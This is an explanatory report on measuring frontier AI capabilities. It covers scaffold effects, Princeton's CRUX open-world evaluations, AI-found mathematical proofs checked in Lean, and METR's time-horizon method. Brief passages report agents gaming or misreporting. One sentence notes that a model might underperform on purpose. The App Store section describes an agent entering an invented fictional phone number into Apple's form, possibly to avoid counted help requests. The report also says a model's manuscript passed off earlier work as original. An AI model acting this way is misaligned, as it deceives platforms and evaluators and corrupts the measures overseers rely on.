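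Testing models in the same scaffold cannot show how general an improvement is. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in the same harness where Sol had scored 7.8%, so the difference came from the model. But Opus 5 was the first model Anthropic developed after the release of ARC-AGI-3, and its improvement over its predecessor was much smaller on a private set of puzzle games. Anthropic may have trained it on similar puzzles. Testers should therefore also change the tasks, which would have shown that the hand-crafted harness worked on only one game.

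Evaluators also need to keep the number of attempts and the token budget the same, since a larger budget can raise scores by itself, particularly in security tests. A model might underperform on purpose, so a low score cannot prove that it lacks an ability. Testing every model in every scaffold quickly becomes expensive, but Starace recommends running at least one alternative scaffold, which is often enough to show that a score depends on it.

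## One app in the App Store: what a single success shows

Starace planned more than 6,000 runs to compare scaffolds. Another 2026 experiment consisted of one full run, in which an AI agent built an iPhone app and got it published in Apple's App Store. This was the first experiment of CRUX (Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations), a project led from Princeton University that tests agents on long, realistic tasks. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) present the result in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* as an early warning of what agents may soon do routinely.

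### The task and the run

Earlier tests had shown that agents can write code, so the researchers asked for a simple app and focused on the bureaucracy of publishing it. Apple requires developers to sign the app with digital certificates, put a privacy policy on a public web page, supply screenshots and fill in questionnaires. Apple's staff then review the app and may send it back. The agent had to handle everything on the developer's side except two steps that Apple reserves for humans: setting up the developer account and releasing the finished app.

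The model was Claude Opus 4.6, running in a general-purpose scaffold called OpenClaw. It had a virtual Mac, an email account and the developer accounts it needed. The setup took about eight hours of human work and $50 in model fees. The researchers also did two dry runs, which stopped before submitting anything to Apple, and fixed the faults they found.

Kapoor and colleagues told the agent that they were evaluating it and would count avoidable requests for help. It could freely hand some obstacles over to a person, such as CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep out software. They argue that an agent that publishes an app has shown it can do so, whether or not it knew it was being tested. That is true of the final result, but the instruction may have influenced how the agent achieved it.

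The agent took about 45 minutes to write a breathing-exercise app, publish a privacy policy, complete the forms and submit the app. Apple approved it ten days later. The app works, although its sound switch does nothing and its App Store screenshot has obvious formatting errors. Since Apple's reviewers raised no objections, the experiment did not show how the agent would respond to a rejection.

The run cost about $1,000. Development and submission cost $25, and the agent spent almost all the rest checking every five minutes whether Apple had replied. Partway through, without being asked, it began giving the checks to helper agents and keeping shorter memory files, which cut the cost from $35 an hour to $3. At the original rate, ten days of waiting would have cost about $8,400.

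### Five interventions and an invented phone number

Humans intervened five times, but Kapoor and colleagues count only one intervention as avoidable. The agent had already received the login details for the Apple developer account but could not find them, so it asked for help. A team member suggested reusing them. The agent then found a stored access key that let it continue checking the app's status without logging in.

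The other four interventions resulted from Apple's rules or infrastructure faults. For example, Apple prevents software from approving two-factor logins, and OpenClaw crashed once and needed a manual restart. The researchers acknowledge that classifying the crash as an infrastructure fault was a judgement call. That classification is reasonable for measuring what Claude can do, but a customer who just wants an app published would probably see the crash as a failure of the product.

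The agent made another mistake that did not lead to an intervention. When Apple's form asked for a phone number, the agent entered one reserved for use in fiction instead of asking for a real one. Apple approved the app anyway, and the researchers found the fake number only later, in the logs. In an essay version of the paper with the same title, Kapoor and colleagues suggest that the agent may have done this because it knew about the evaluation and so had a reason to avoid asking for help, which would have increased the number of interventions. That number is therefore an unreliable measure of autonomy unless someone also checks what the agent did when it didn't ask for help.

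It also matters whether the same help would be necessary next time. *MatHarness* (2026), a paper on automating research in materials science, divides human intervention into two parts:

H = H_cap + H_run

H_cap is one-time help, including corrections that become permanent instructions, and H_run is the help that every run needs. In the App Store experiment, the eight hours of setup count as H_cap. Help with the lost login details probably does too, since a note in the agent's instructions could prevent the problem from happening again. Approving each release counts as H_run.

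This distinction matters for spam, because a spammer would pay for the setup once and could then submit many apps. At $25 each, a thousand submissions would cost $25,000 in model fees, assuming a cheaper way of checking their status. Nobody knows how many Apple would accept. The average cost per published app would be $25 if Apple accepted all of them and $250 if it accepted one in ten. Kapoor and colleagues notified Apple's product security team four weeks before publishing their results.

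### Average and best-case performance

Most benchmarks measure average performance over many tasks. On a test of real freelance jobs, for example, the leading models now produce passable work about a fifth of the time, up from 2.5% for the best agent a year earlier, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. Such an average helps a company decide whether to give its work to an agent, but Apple cannot learn from it whether any agent can already get an app through its review process.

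Kapoor and colleagues argue that early warning requires knowing the best an agent can do with enough money and help getting past incidental obstacles. A capability that is expensive and unreliable today may soon be cheap and common, and institutions need time to prepare. Benchmarks are poorly suited to measuring this. An agent may fail a task because of a CAPTCHA, and testers can't step in every time across hundreds of tasks. Large budgets are also impractical at that scale, since a hundred runs at $1,000 each would cost $100,000.

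Benchmarks can overestimate ability as well. If a task is precise enough to grade automatically, developers can also train on it, so scores may rise without the model becoming more useful.

The researchers therefore recommend adding *open-world evaluations*, in which testers give an agent one or a few long, realistic tasks and closely study what it does. They classify evaluations along five dimensions, none of which is decisive by itself. The table applies the dimensions to the App Store experiment and to an earlier project in which Claude agents wrote a compiler.

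| Dimension | Typical open-world evaluation | App Store experiment | C compiler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | Real users, services or platforms | Apple's real store and reviewers | Closed test environment |
| Complexity and duration | Days or weeks of human work in many connected steps | 45 minutes of work, then ten days of review | Two weeks |
| Number of tasks | One or a few | One | One |
| Human intervention | Allowed for incidental obstacles | Five interventions | Humans monitored the agents |
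| Method of evaluation | Mainly close analysis of logs | Log analysis, with publication as the success criterion | Qualitative assessment and standard test suites |

The App Store task is a borderline case on duration, because most of the ten days consisted of waiting.

### The $20,000 compiler

A compiler translates programmers' code into instructions a processor can run. In February 2026 Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic described how a team of Claude agents had built one from scratch for the programming language C. It cost about $20,000. According to Kapoor and colleagues, the compiler could compile the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. It also passed 99% of a demanding set of tests for GCC, a standard C compiler.

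But the compiler produced less efficient code than GCC, even with GCC's optimisations switched off. When the compiler's own code reached about 100,000 lines, bug fixes began to break features that already worked. Users also complained that, as supplied, it failed to compile "hello world", the short program beginners traditionally write first.

Some observers thought the project had compressed months of expert work into days, while others thought it had produced a poor compiler. Kapoor and colleagues say much of this disagreement arose because no one clearly stated what the project was meant to measure. The project was strong evidence that agents can work productively for a long time on a well-specified task, but much weaker evidence that they can write software fit for everyday use. Epoch AI's *rip classic benchmarks* treats whether AI-written compilers can match human-written ones in quality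 and efficiency as a separate question worth testing.

The App Store experiment had a clearer criterion for success, since Apple either publishes an app or doesn't. But Apple approved an app with a broken sound switch, so publication is only a rough measure of quality.

### What a sample of one can support

Kapoor and colleagues accept that each of these experiments has a sample of one, follows no standard procedure and is hard to reproduce, and they do not claim that anyone can fully overcome these problems. They argue that such experiments still provide early warnings and reveal behaviour that benchmarks miss. This argument is convincing for feasibility, because one well-documented success is enough to show that an agent can publish a simple app with very little help under these conditions.

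It says much less about reliability. An agent that succeeds only 5% of the time would still succeed on a single attempt one time in twenty. By the usual 95% standard, one success in one attempt therefore rules out only success rates below 5%. If n independent attempts all succeed, the lower limit is

0.05^(1/n)

This gives 37% after three successes in a row and 74% after ten. Other tests suggest reliability is still a problem. UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts* reports on ShellBench, a benchmark that runs each personal-assistant task three times under identical conditions. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded all three times on fewer than half of the tasks.

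The experiment cannot be used to rank models, since it tested only one and ran it once. Rankings can also depend on the scaffold, as they did on GAIA and ShellBench. On ShellBench, GPT-6 Astra beat Claude Fable 5.2 in one scaffold and lost to it in another. Nor does the experiment strictly show that a model crossed a capability threshold, because the researchers report no failed attempt by an earlier model at the same task.

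To make open-world evaluations more useful, Kapoor and colleagues recommend that testers

- state what ability they are measuring and what a success would imply;
- record when, why and how humans intervene;
- analyse the agent's logs and publish them;
- monitor the agent automatically while it works;
- do dry runs first;
- report the cost.

They also want testers to report success per dollar or over many attempts (pass@k) where possible. Only this last suggestion deals directly with the small sample. The others make a single run easier to check and interpret. For example, published logs let outsiders confirm that the agent invented a phone number, but not estimate how often it would do so.

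Logs are also limited evidence of why something happened. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) recommends treating a cause inferred from a log as a hypothesis, then changing the suspected cause and rerunning the agent several times. *Transect* (2026), which presents a tool for studying long agent runs, calls its own analysis of one case "descriptive rather than confirmatory". Kapoor and colleagues attribute the lost login details to poor memory management, not to an inability to log in. This is plausible, especially because the agent recovered after a hint. Restarting it several times from just before the problem, with and without a reminder, would be a better test and much cheaper than publishing ten more apps.

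### The second experiment: two rejected papers

A second CRUX experiment, published in the summer of 2026, had a very different result. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the main research questions of two unpublished papers. One paper was about controlling a language model's personality traits by changing its weights, the numbers it learns in training. The other was about detecting when a model that analyses tables of data has become less accurate. The papers' original authors reviewed the agents' work as they would a conference submission.

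Claude Opus 4.8, again running in OpenClaw, had $3,000 in model credits for each paper, as well as computing power for experiments. The researchers also helped by fixing a bug in OpenClaw, extending the five-day deadline by a day and asking the agents to rewrite their papers more clearly. The original authors still rejected both papers, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1.

The agents did all the engineering, including debugging rented computers and running hundreds of experiments. This surprised the project's collaborators, nearly all of whom had predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors. The agents' research judgement was much weaker. They proposed sensible ideas but abandoned them after small tests, often on artificial data. When AI reviewers criticised their drafts, they mostly added caveats instead of trying a new approach. Both agents finished with more than half of their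 model credits unspent.

Better elicitation might have produced a success, so the researchers repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's scaffold. This agent found better data but made many of the same mistakes, and it spent its $3,000 in just over two days. This result makes it less likely that OpenClaw alone caused the failure. However, the researchers had spent less time refining the Codex setup, and they could not test Anthropic's strongest model, Fable 5, because the company had limited the model's abilities in AI research.

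Two papers are also a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the submissions, and they may have preferred their own methods. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, two of the project's leaders acknowledge that their well-known views on whether AI will soon automate its own development could have influenced the work. They want people who disagree to join the core team, and they plan to repeat the test with more papers, newer models and better scaffolds.

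## Open problems in mathematics: checked proofs and who found them

The verdicts on the two rejected papers depended partly on judgement, but a computer can check a mathematical proof step by step. Contamination is also less of a worry, because the solution to an unsolved problem can't be in a model's training data. In the autumn of 2026, AI models solved several of the best-known open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. Where a computer has checked the proof, their success is not in doubt. It is harder to tell how much mathematicians contributed, how often the models failed and how much the models relied on published ideas.

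### How a computer checks a proof

Lean is a programming language for writing proofs. A theorem in Lean is a formal statement, and its proof is code that must derive the statement from definitions, earlier theorems and a few basic axioms. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* describes how a small program called the kernel checks the steps for gaps. The kernel follows fixed logical rules and contains no language model, so it makes no difference how persuasive a faulty argument sounds.

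However, the kernel can have bugs. The security company Trail of Bits found one that affected all stable versions of Lean up to 4.33.1. In the company's *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), Lean accepts a very short fake proof of a theorem whose real proof takes millions of lines. Lean's developers have fixed the bug, but it shows why important proofs should go through several independently written checkers.

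People also have to confirm that the proof adds no axioms and that the formal statement matches the original problem. The kernel would also accept a valid proof of a slightly easier statement.

### The Riemann hypothesis: a mathematician guides the model

Prime numbers become rarer as numbers get larger, and the Riemann hypothesis concerns how regularly this happens. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann linked the primes to the zeta function, which for large enough s is the sum

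ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

Mathematicians extend this function to other complex numbers. The extended function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the Riemann hypothesis is that all its other zeros have real part 1/2. If so, the standard estimate of the number of primes below x is off by at most about √x times a slowly growing factor.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, probably more than all the Lean code humans have ever written, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. The communities that maintain Lean and its main mathematics library, Mathlib, certified the proof the next day.

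*黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (unwire.hk, 2026) reports that dozens of people compiled Levent Alpöge's Lean code without errors, and that two comparison tools confirmed that it proves the Riemann hypothesis as already stated in Mathlib. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology confirmed that the main theorems use only Lean's three standard axioms. Several separate checkers also accepted the proof. *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mint, 2026) reports that two of these checkers come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect argument.

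The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each of seven Millennium Prize Problems, including this one. Under its rules, a solution must appear in a suitable publication, and at least two years must then pass before the prize can be awarded.

International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how Alpöge, who asked the initial question, also directed the project towards a promising approach, after which Claude made advances that went beyond Alpöge's command of some of the mathematics. International Business Times' *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) gives an example. Claude suggested how long to make the argument's chain of theta lifts, which turn one kind of highly symmetric function into another. Alpöge said that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

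This capability crossing is better documented than most because an earlier failed attempt was reported. In August 2026, Anthropic said it had asked a Claude model to attempt the Riemann hypothesis. The model didn't find a proof, but it improved a bound in a closely related question about the zeros from 41.6% to 67.2%, according to Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem*. Anthropic did not expect that technique to lead to a proof.

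Three months later Claude and Alpöge succeeded together. A better model, Alpöge's guidance or both could explain the difference. To tell which, Anthropic would have to test the November model on the problem without Alpöge's guidance and the August model with it.

Humans may also have been close to a proof without AI. Hours after Alpöge's announcement, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil announced a 900-page draft proof by Alessandro Maria Masullo, who had not used AI and had shared the work with colleagues months before. Mathematicians are still checking the draft.

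### The Exponential Time Hypothesis: a model finds the algorithm

The Exponential Time Hypothesis concerns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT. Each puzzle has n variables, which can be true or false, and a list of conditions such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". The task is to decide whether some choice of values satisfies every condition. Trying all the combinations takes 2^n steps. The hypothesis was that any algorithm would still need exponentially many steps on the hardest puzzles, at least 2^(δn) for some fixed number δ greater than zero.

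Refuting the hypothesis required an algorithm with running time 2^o(n), meaning that the exponent grows more slowly than n, as n / log n does. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI had found such an algorithm. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that researchers had long assumed the hypothesis was true, with consequences for fields from computational biology to database management. The refutation doesn't settle whether P equals NP, the more famous question of whether puzzles like 3-SAT have a truly fast algorithm.

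Anthropic published its own refutation that month, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*. An internal Claude model had found the core algorithm with no human input on 16 October, ten days before OpenAI's announcement, so the model could not have taken the idea from that announcement.

This is stronger evidence than the Riemann proof of what a model can do alone, because nobody steered Claude towards the algorithm. But humans had already stated the hypothesis precisely and identified it as important. In the laboratory projects, finding a worthwhile question was a substantial part of the work.

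### OpenAI's 4,000 problems

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, to which it had given about 4,000 problems. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the manuscripts form 372 families of related results, each with a main result that may be accompanied by consequences or alternative proofs. The families contain solutions or significant progress.

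The method taught in schools for multiplying two n × n matrices (tables of numbers) takes about n^3 steps. Mathematicians had reduced the exponent to about 2.37, and OpenAI's model reduced it to 2.25, although nobody has yet found a practical case where the new method is faster. The model also proved that the zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. This limits the error in the estimate of the number of primes below x to roughly x^(7/8). For x = 10^24, that is 10^21, compared with 10^12 under the full hypothesis.

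Most of the results involved little human input. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that a single agent responding to a single prompt produced nearly all of them. The result about the zeta function is an exception, and people also edited its manuscript. *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) quotes a line of the prompt that told the model to produce a full solution even if the problem was "open". Without this simple elicitation, a model might reply that nobody knows the answer.

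| Event in 2026 | What people contributed | What the model contributed | What is known about attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis, November | Alpöge guided the approach | Claude supplied ideas and outpaced Alpöge near the end | An earlier Claude model failed in August |
| Exponential Time Hypothesis, Anthropic's refutation, October | No input into the core algorithm | Claude found the core algorithm | One reported success |
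| OpenAI's release, October | Usually one prompt per problem | One agent usually did the mathematics | About 4,000 problems |

Only OpenAI's release allows an estimate of a success rate. If each family counts as one problem, the rate is 372 out of 4,000, or about 9%.

This figure is approximate. It counts significant progress as success, so the rate of complete solutions is lower. But International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* describes the manuscripts as the results OpenAI judged significant enough to publish, so the model may have solved other problems that OpenAI left out. OpenAI also chose the list of problems, and a list with more famous problems would probably have given a lower rate.

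Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that several mathematicians suspect OpenAI's model posed some of the questions itself, because they were very specific or went against what experts believed. OpenAI did not answer a question about this.

As with Codex's programming tasks, the 9% average does not give the model's chance of solving each problem. OpenAI would have to repeat the attempts to find out how many of the remaining problems are worth another try.

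### Three withdrawals and a partial check

A day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts because of a sign error. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), the error invalidated the main argument of one and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others, repairing proofs in some of them. None of the withdrawn manuscripts had a Lean proof.

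Three out of 722 (0.4%) had been withdrawn after one day, but this is not the error rate. Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. The concern is mainly about the results without a Lean proof, which make up more than half of the total.

At the time of the release, 127 of the 372 published results (34%) came with Lean code, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026). That is about 3% of the 4,000 problems the model tried. OpenAI has been adding more, and Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) gives a later figure of about 42% of the main results. These figures suggest that roughly 4% of the problems tried have a machine-checked result and 9% have a published one.

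Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, thinks OpenAI should have announced the Lean-checked results first. This would have avoided the withdrawals without hiding anything for long, since OpenAI could have published the other results as their proofs passed.

Even a manuscript with Lean code needs some care, because Lean checks only the code, not the accompanying text. In September OpenAI's model solved another Millennium problem, Navier–Stokes, which concerns whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge and colleagues found that the Lean proof does not match the argument in the paper, though Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution. OpenAI suggests that its models may have found two different proofs, in which case Lean has checked only one.

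An announcement can also overstate a theorem's significance. In October OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematical basis of particle physics, exists in a rigorous sense, and described this as part of another Millennium problem. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a blog post by Peter Woit of Columbia University, objects that under the official problem description, this weak kind of existence does not count unless the proof also establishes further properties. The objection does not dispute the Lean proof, but it makes the result a smaller step towards the prize problem than the announcement suggested.

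### What a list of successes leaves out

In August 2026, two months before the large release, OpenAI announced ten results by an early version of its model Astra. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* put the cost of the tokens needed to find the solutions at roughly $2,000. Willison (2026), in *1st August 2026*, took this as the price per problem and pointed out that OpenAI had not said how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success. If it had tried a hundred problems to get those ten solutions, each solution would have cost $20,000, rather than the $2,000 it would have cost if it had tried only ten.

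thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* reports that OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said the company had tried other major problems without success. Without knowing how many, outsiders could not tell whether the model was reliable or OpenAI had simply tried many problems.

The October release gives the number of problems but doesn't list the failures. Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish them. A list would show whether the model does better in some fields than others, and would give testers of the next model a set of problems to start with. If the next model solved one under the same conditions, that would be good evidence that it had crossed a capability threshold.

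Results for older models are also missing. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The Intrinsic Perspective's *But Dumbo could already fly?* argues that such a success shows progress only if previous models could not have done the same. It reports that a mathematician got the publicly available ChatGPT 5.5 Pro to reproduce the result. This was an imperfect control, because a model is easier to guide when one already knows that the conjecture is false. Still, the result may owe more to someone trying the problem than to a more capable model.

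Some results in the October release are new mathematics but may not show that OpenAI's unreleased model has a new ability. thezvi quotes a user whose agents, running on Astra and other existing models, had already solved some of the problems.

Epoch AI notes that nobody knows how many people have set AI models to work on open questions from Erdős, or which models, scaffolds and computing budgets they used. To address this, it gives every model the same 68 questions and counts failures as well as successes. A model must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean. The set will need replacing as solutions appear, because later models can learn those solutions in training.

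### Compute and scaffolds

OpenAI reports that the published results took an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking each. This average excludes failed attempts. If those also took three hours each, including them would raise the average to 4,000 × 3 / 372, or about 32 hours per result. Failed attempts may well have taken longer, since a model can stop once it finds a proof.

Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that OpenAI withheld the amount of compute used for each problem. Sutherland advises treating the claim that one prompt and one agent were used as unverified until others can replicate it, which they cannot do while the model is unreleased.

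For the Navier–Stokes project, OpenAI used the same model in a large swarm of agents and reportedly spent millions of dollars on computing. The 9% success rate came from a cheaper, simpler setup. It probably underestimates what the model could do with better elicitation, but nobody has published a comparison of the two setups on the same problems.

### A proof can be correct without being new

Lean cannot check whether a result or its main idea has appeared before. As in the laboratory projects, people have to search the literature to establish that a result is new, and even specialists miss earlier work. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains that the model had found existing solutions in published papers. Thomas Bloom, who owns the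 website that listed the problems, used "open" to mean only that he did not know of a solution.

That kind of mistake is very unlikely for the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians have watched closely for more than 160 years. It is more likely for obscure questions, and a list of 4,000 probably contains some.

The key step in a new proof can also come from earlier work. One of OpenAI's August results improved the best estimate of how densely balls can fit together in spaces of a thousand or more dimensions. Scientific American reports that the proof depends on an argument from a 2016 paper by a mathematician named Miller and a collaborator, and that the manuscript presented this argument as original. Miller accuses OpenAI of effectively plagiarising the work.

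Human mathematicians also build on earlier papers, and combining known ideas is a real ability. But mathematicians are supposed to cite the papers they use, and the missing citation made the model look more original than it was.

### How mathematicians see the results

Some mathematicians consider the October release a turning point. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University wrote that a human who proved the zeta function result would have earned "an instant Fields Medal", according to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*. Michael Douglas of Harvard University spoke of "a new era" for mathematics and mathematical physics.

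Others found many of the manuscripts less useful. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty of those in number theory and found seven relevant. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop, while Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile found that the ones he looked at cited other authors better.

The deeper disagreement is about what a proof is for. After the Navier–Stokes announcement, more than two dozen winners of the Fields Medal, the most prestigious prize in mathematics, signed an open letter. They warned that using open problems to test models could close off lines of research without producing new techniques or understanding. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University, who uses AI in research, believes the 166-page Navier–Stokes proof could help the field after serious rewriting, but told NPR that "as of today, the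 paper doesn't teach us much" (*AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, 2026).

The Association for Human Mathematics, whose members pledge not to work with commercial AI companies, has urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. The Indian Express article *‘Mathematicians did not ask for this’* reports the association's view that releasing over 700 files at once demonstrates power rather than scholarship.

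These objections matter for the future of mathematics, but they don't weaken the evidence that the models can solve such problems. James Maynard, a Fields medallist at the University of Oxford, was "super excited" about the Riemann proof, which no human yet fully understands, but also found it "slightly unsatisfying" that the proof came from AI.

### Fields without a proof checker

Mathematics suits AI unusually well. Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* points out that mathematical answers are right or wrong, so models can learn from their mistakes during training. Proof checkers such as Lean also make unreliable models useful, because they can pick out the one valid proof among a hundred with little effort. In most other fields, a 9% success rate would mean a lot of wasted work.

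Understanding AI suggests that the skills behind the Riemann proof may not extend far beyond abstract subjects such as mathematics and coding. The rejected papers in the CRUX experiment are consistent with this, but they did not come from the internal models that produced the autumn's proofs. A fairer test would give those models an open-ended research question outside mathematics.

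## Time horizons: measuring progress on a continuous scale

A mathematical proof is either complete or not, so a first success is easy to date. But most abilities improve gradually, as models solve slightly harder tasks slightly more often. The evaluator METR therefore uses a continuous measure called the *time horizon*, which is the length of task a model can complete with a given probability, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

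### From human working time to a curve

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the easiest, picking out the shell script from four file names, takes a person about three seconds. Another takes a person about an hour and involves writing a program that converts data from one format to another, working out the rules from examples alone. One eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies run thirty times faster.

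The researchers timed professionals with an average of about five years' relevant experience on most of the tasks. The professionals made more than 800 attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, which one very slow attempt distorts less than it would an ordinary mean. The researchers had to estimate the length of 21 tasks.

AI agents then attempted each task about eight times, and the researchers counted each attempt as a success or a failure. For each model, they fitted a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that here falls from near 100% on short tasks to near 0% on long ones:

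p = σ(β × (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

In this formula, p is the probability of success, t is the task's length, h is the model's 50% horizon and β is the steepness of the curve. When t equals h, the difference between the logarithms is zero and p is 50%. The researchers choose the values of h and β that best fit the model's successes and failures.

The 80% horizon is the task length at which p is 0.8, which happens when β × (log h − log t) equals ln 4, or about 1.39. With logarithms to base 2, β is the slope per doubling of task length. If β is 0.6, the task has to be 1.39 / 0.6 = 2.3 doublings shorter than h, or about one-fifth as long. A 50% horizon of five hours then implies an 80% horizon of about one hour.

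Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. In a January note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) cautions that the two are not independent, because the fitted curve has only two adjustable numbers. If a model improves on long tasks it rarely solves, the curve gets flatter, and the 80% horizon can fall even though the model hasn't become worse at anything.

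A model can reliably complete some tasks as long as its 50% horizon and reliably fail others. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks lasting between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon also doesn't indicate how long an agent can work unattended, since agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

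### Crossings and surprises

A threshold on this scale depends on the chosen reliability as well as the task length. A model may cross an eight-hour threshold at 50% reliability but remain far below eight hours at 80%.

The definition of a time horizon can change the apparent rate of progress. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* measures the task length up to which a model is more reliable than the people METR timed. By this measure, horizons doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period.

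Because the trend matters more than any one crossing, a surprise on this scale is a departure from it. If the best model has a horizon of h₀ and horizons double every T months, the expected horizon m months later is

h = h₀ × 2^(m / T)

Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives an example of such a surprise. In January 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest 50% horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. The record at the time was about five hours, held by Claude Opus 4.5. Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. At a doubling time of 4.3 months, METR's estimate for the period since 2023, the expected horizon was about 7.5 hours, so Opus 4.6 was about three months ahead of the trend.

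However, the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the data were also compatible with 7.5 hours. Cotra did not take the 12-hour figure literally, but still concluded that the January forecast had been much too conservative. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, was more cautious because the apparent acceleration could be a statistical artefact.

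An earlier departure from the trend held up better. Kwa and colleagues found that the time horizon of OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, was above the long-run trend by more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.006). They suggested that progress might have sped up since 2024, and METR's later estimates also show faster growth from that year.

### Published horizons and doubling times

The table shows estimates that METR published between January and May 2026, based on a larger set of 228 tasks. The first four rows come from January, when METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting a modelling mistake had lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, so the January figures for those models are probably a little high. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives the figure for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

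| Model | Estimate from | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | January 2026 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| o3 | January 2026 | 2.0 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | January 2026 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | January 2026 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early) | May 2026 | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

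The doubling time depends on the start date. In the January update, it was 196 days measured from 2019, 131 days from 2023 (interval 107 to 161) and 89 days from 2024. Some of the recent speed comes from the choice of tasks. With the original 170 tasks, the doubling time from 2023 was 165 days. The new set lowered the time-horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend line steeper.

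Forecasts depend on which doubling time is used. Going from 16 hours to a working month of 167 hours takes about 3.4 doublings. A model would reach that point in the summer of 2027 if horizons doubled every 131 days from May 2026, or in early 2028 if they doubled every 196 days. Kwa and colleagues' original extrapolation gave a date between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

METR has more confidence in the trend than in any single horizon estimate. An unusually easy set of tasks makes every model's measured horizon longer, but the slope of the trend stays roughly the same.

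### Security horizons

The UK AI Security Institute has applied the same method to cybersecurity tasks. In November 2025 it estimated that horizons were doubling every 8 months, at both 50% and 80% reliability. By February 2026 it estimated that the 80% horizon had been doubling every 4.7 months since reasoning models arrived in late 2024, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Horizons grow 2.8-fold in a year if they double every 8 months, and 5.9-fold if they double every 4.7 months.

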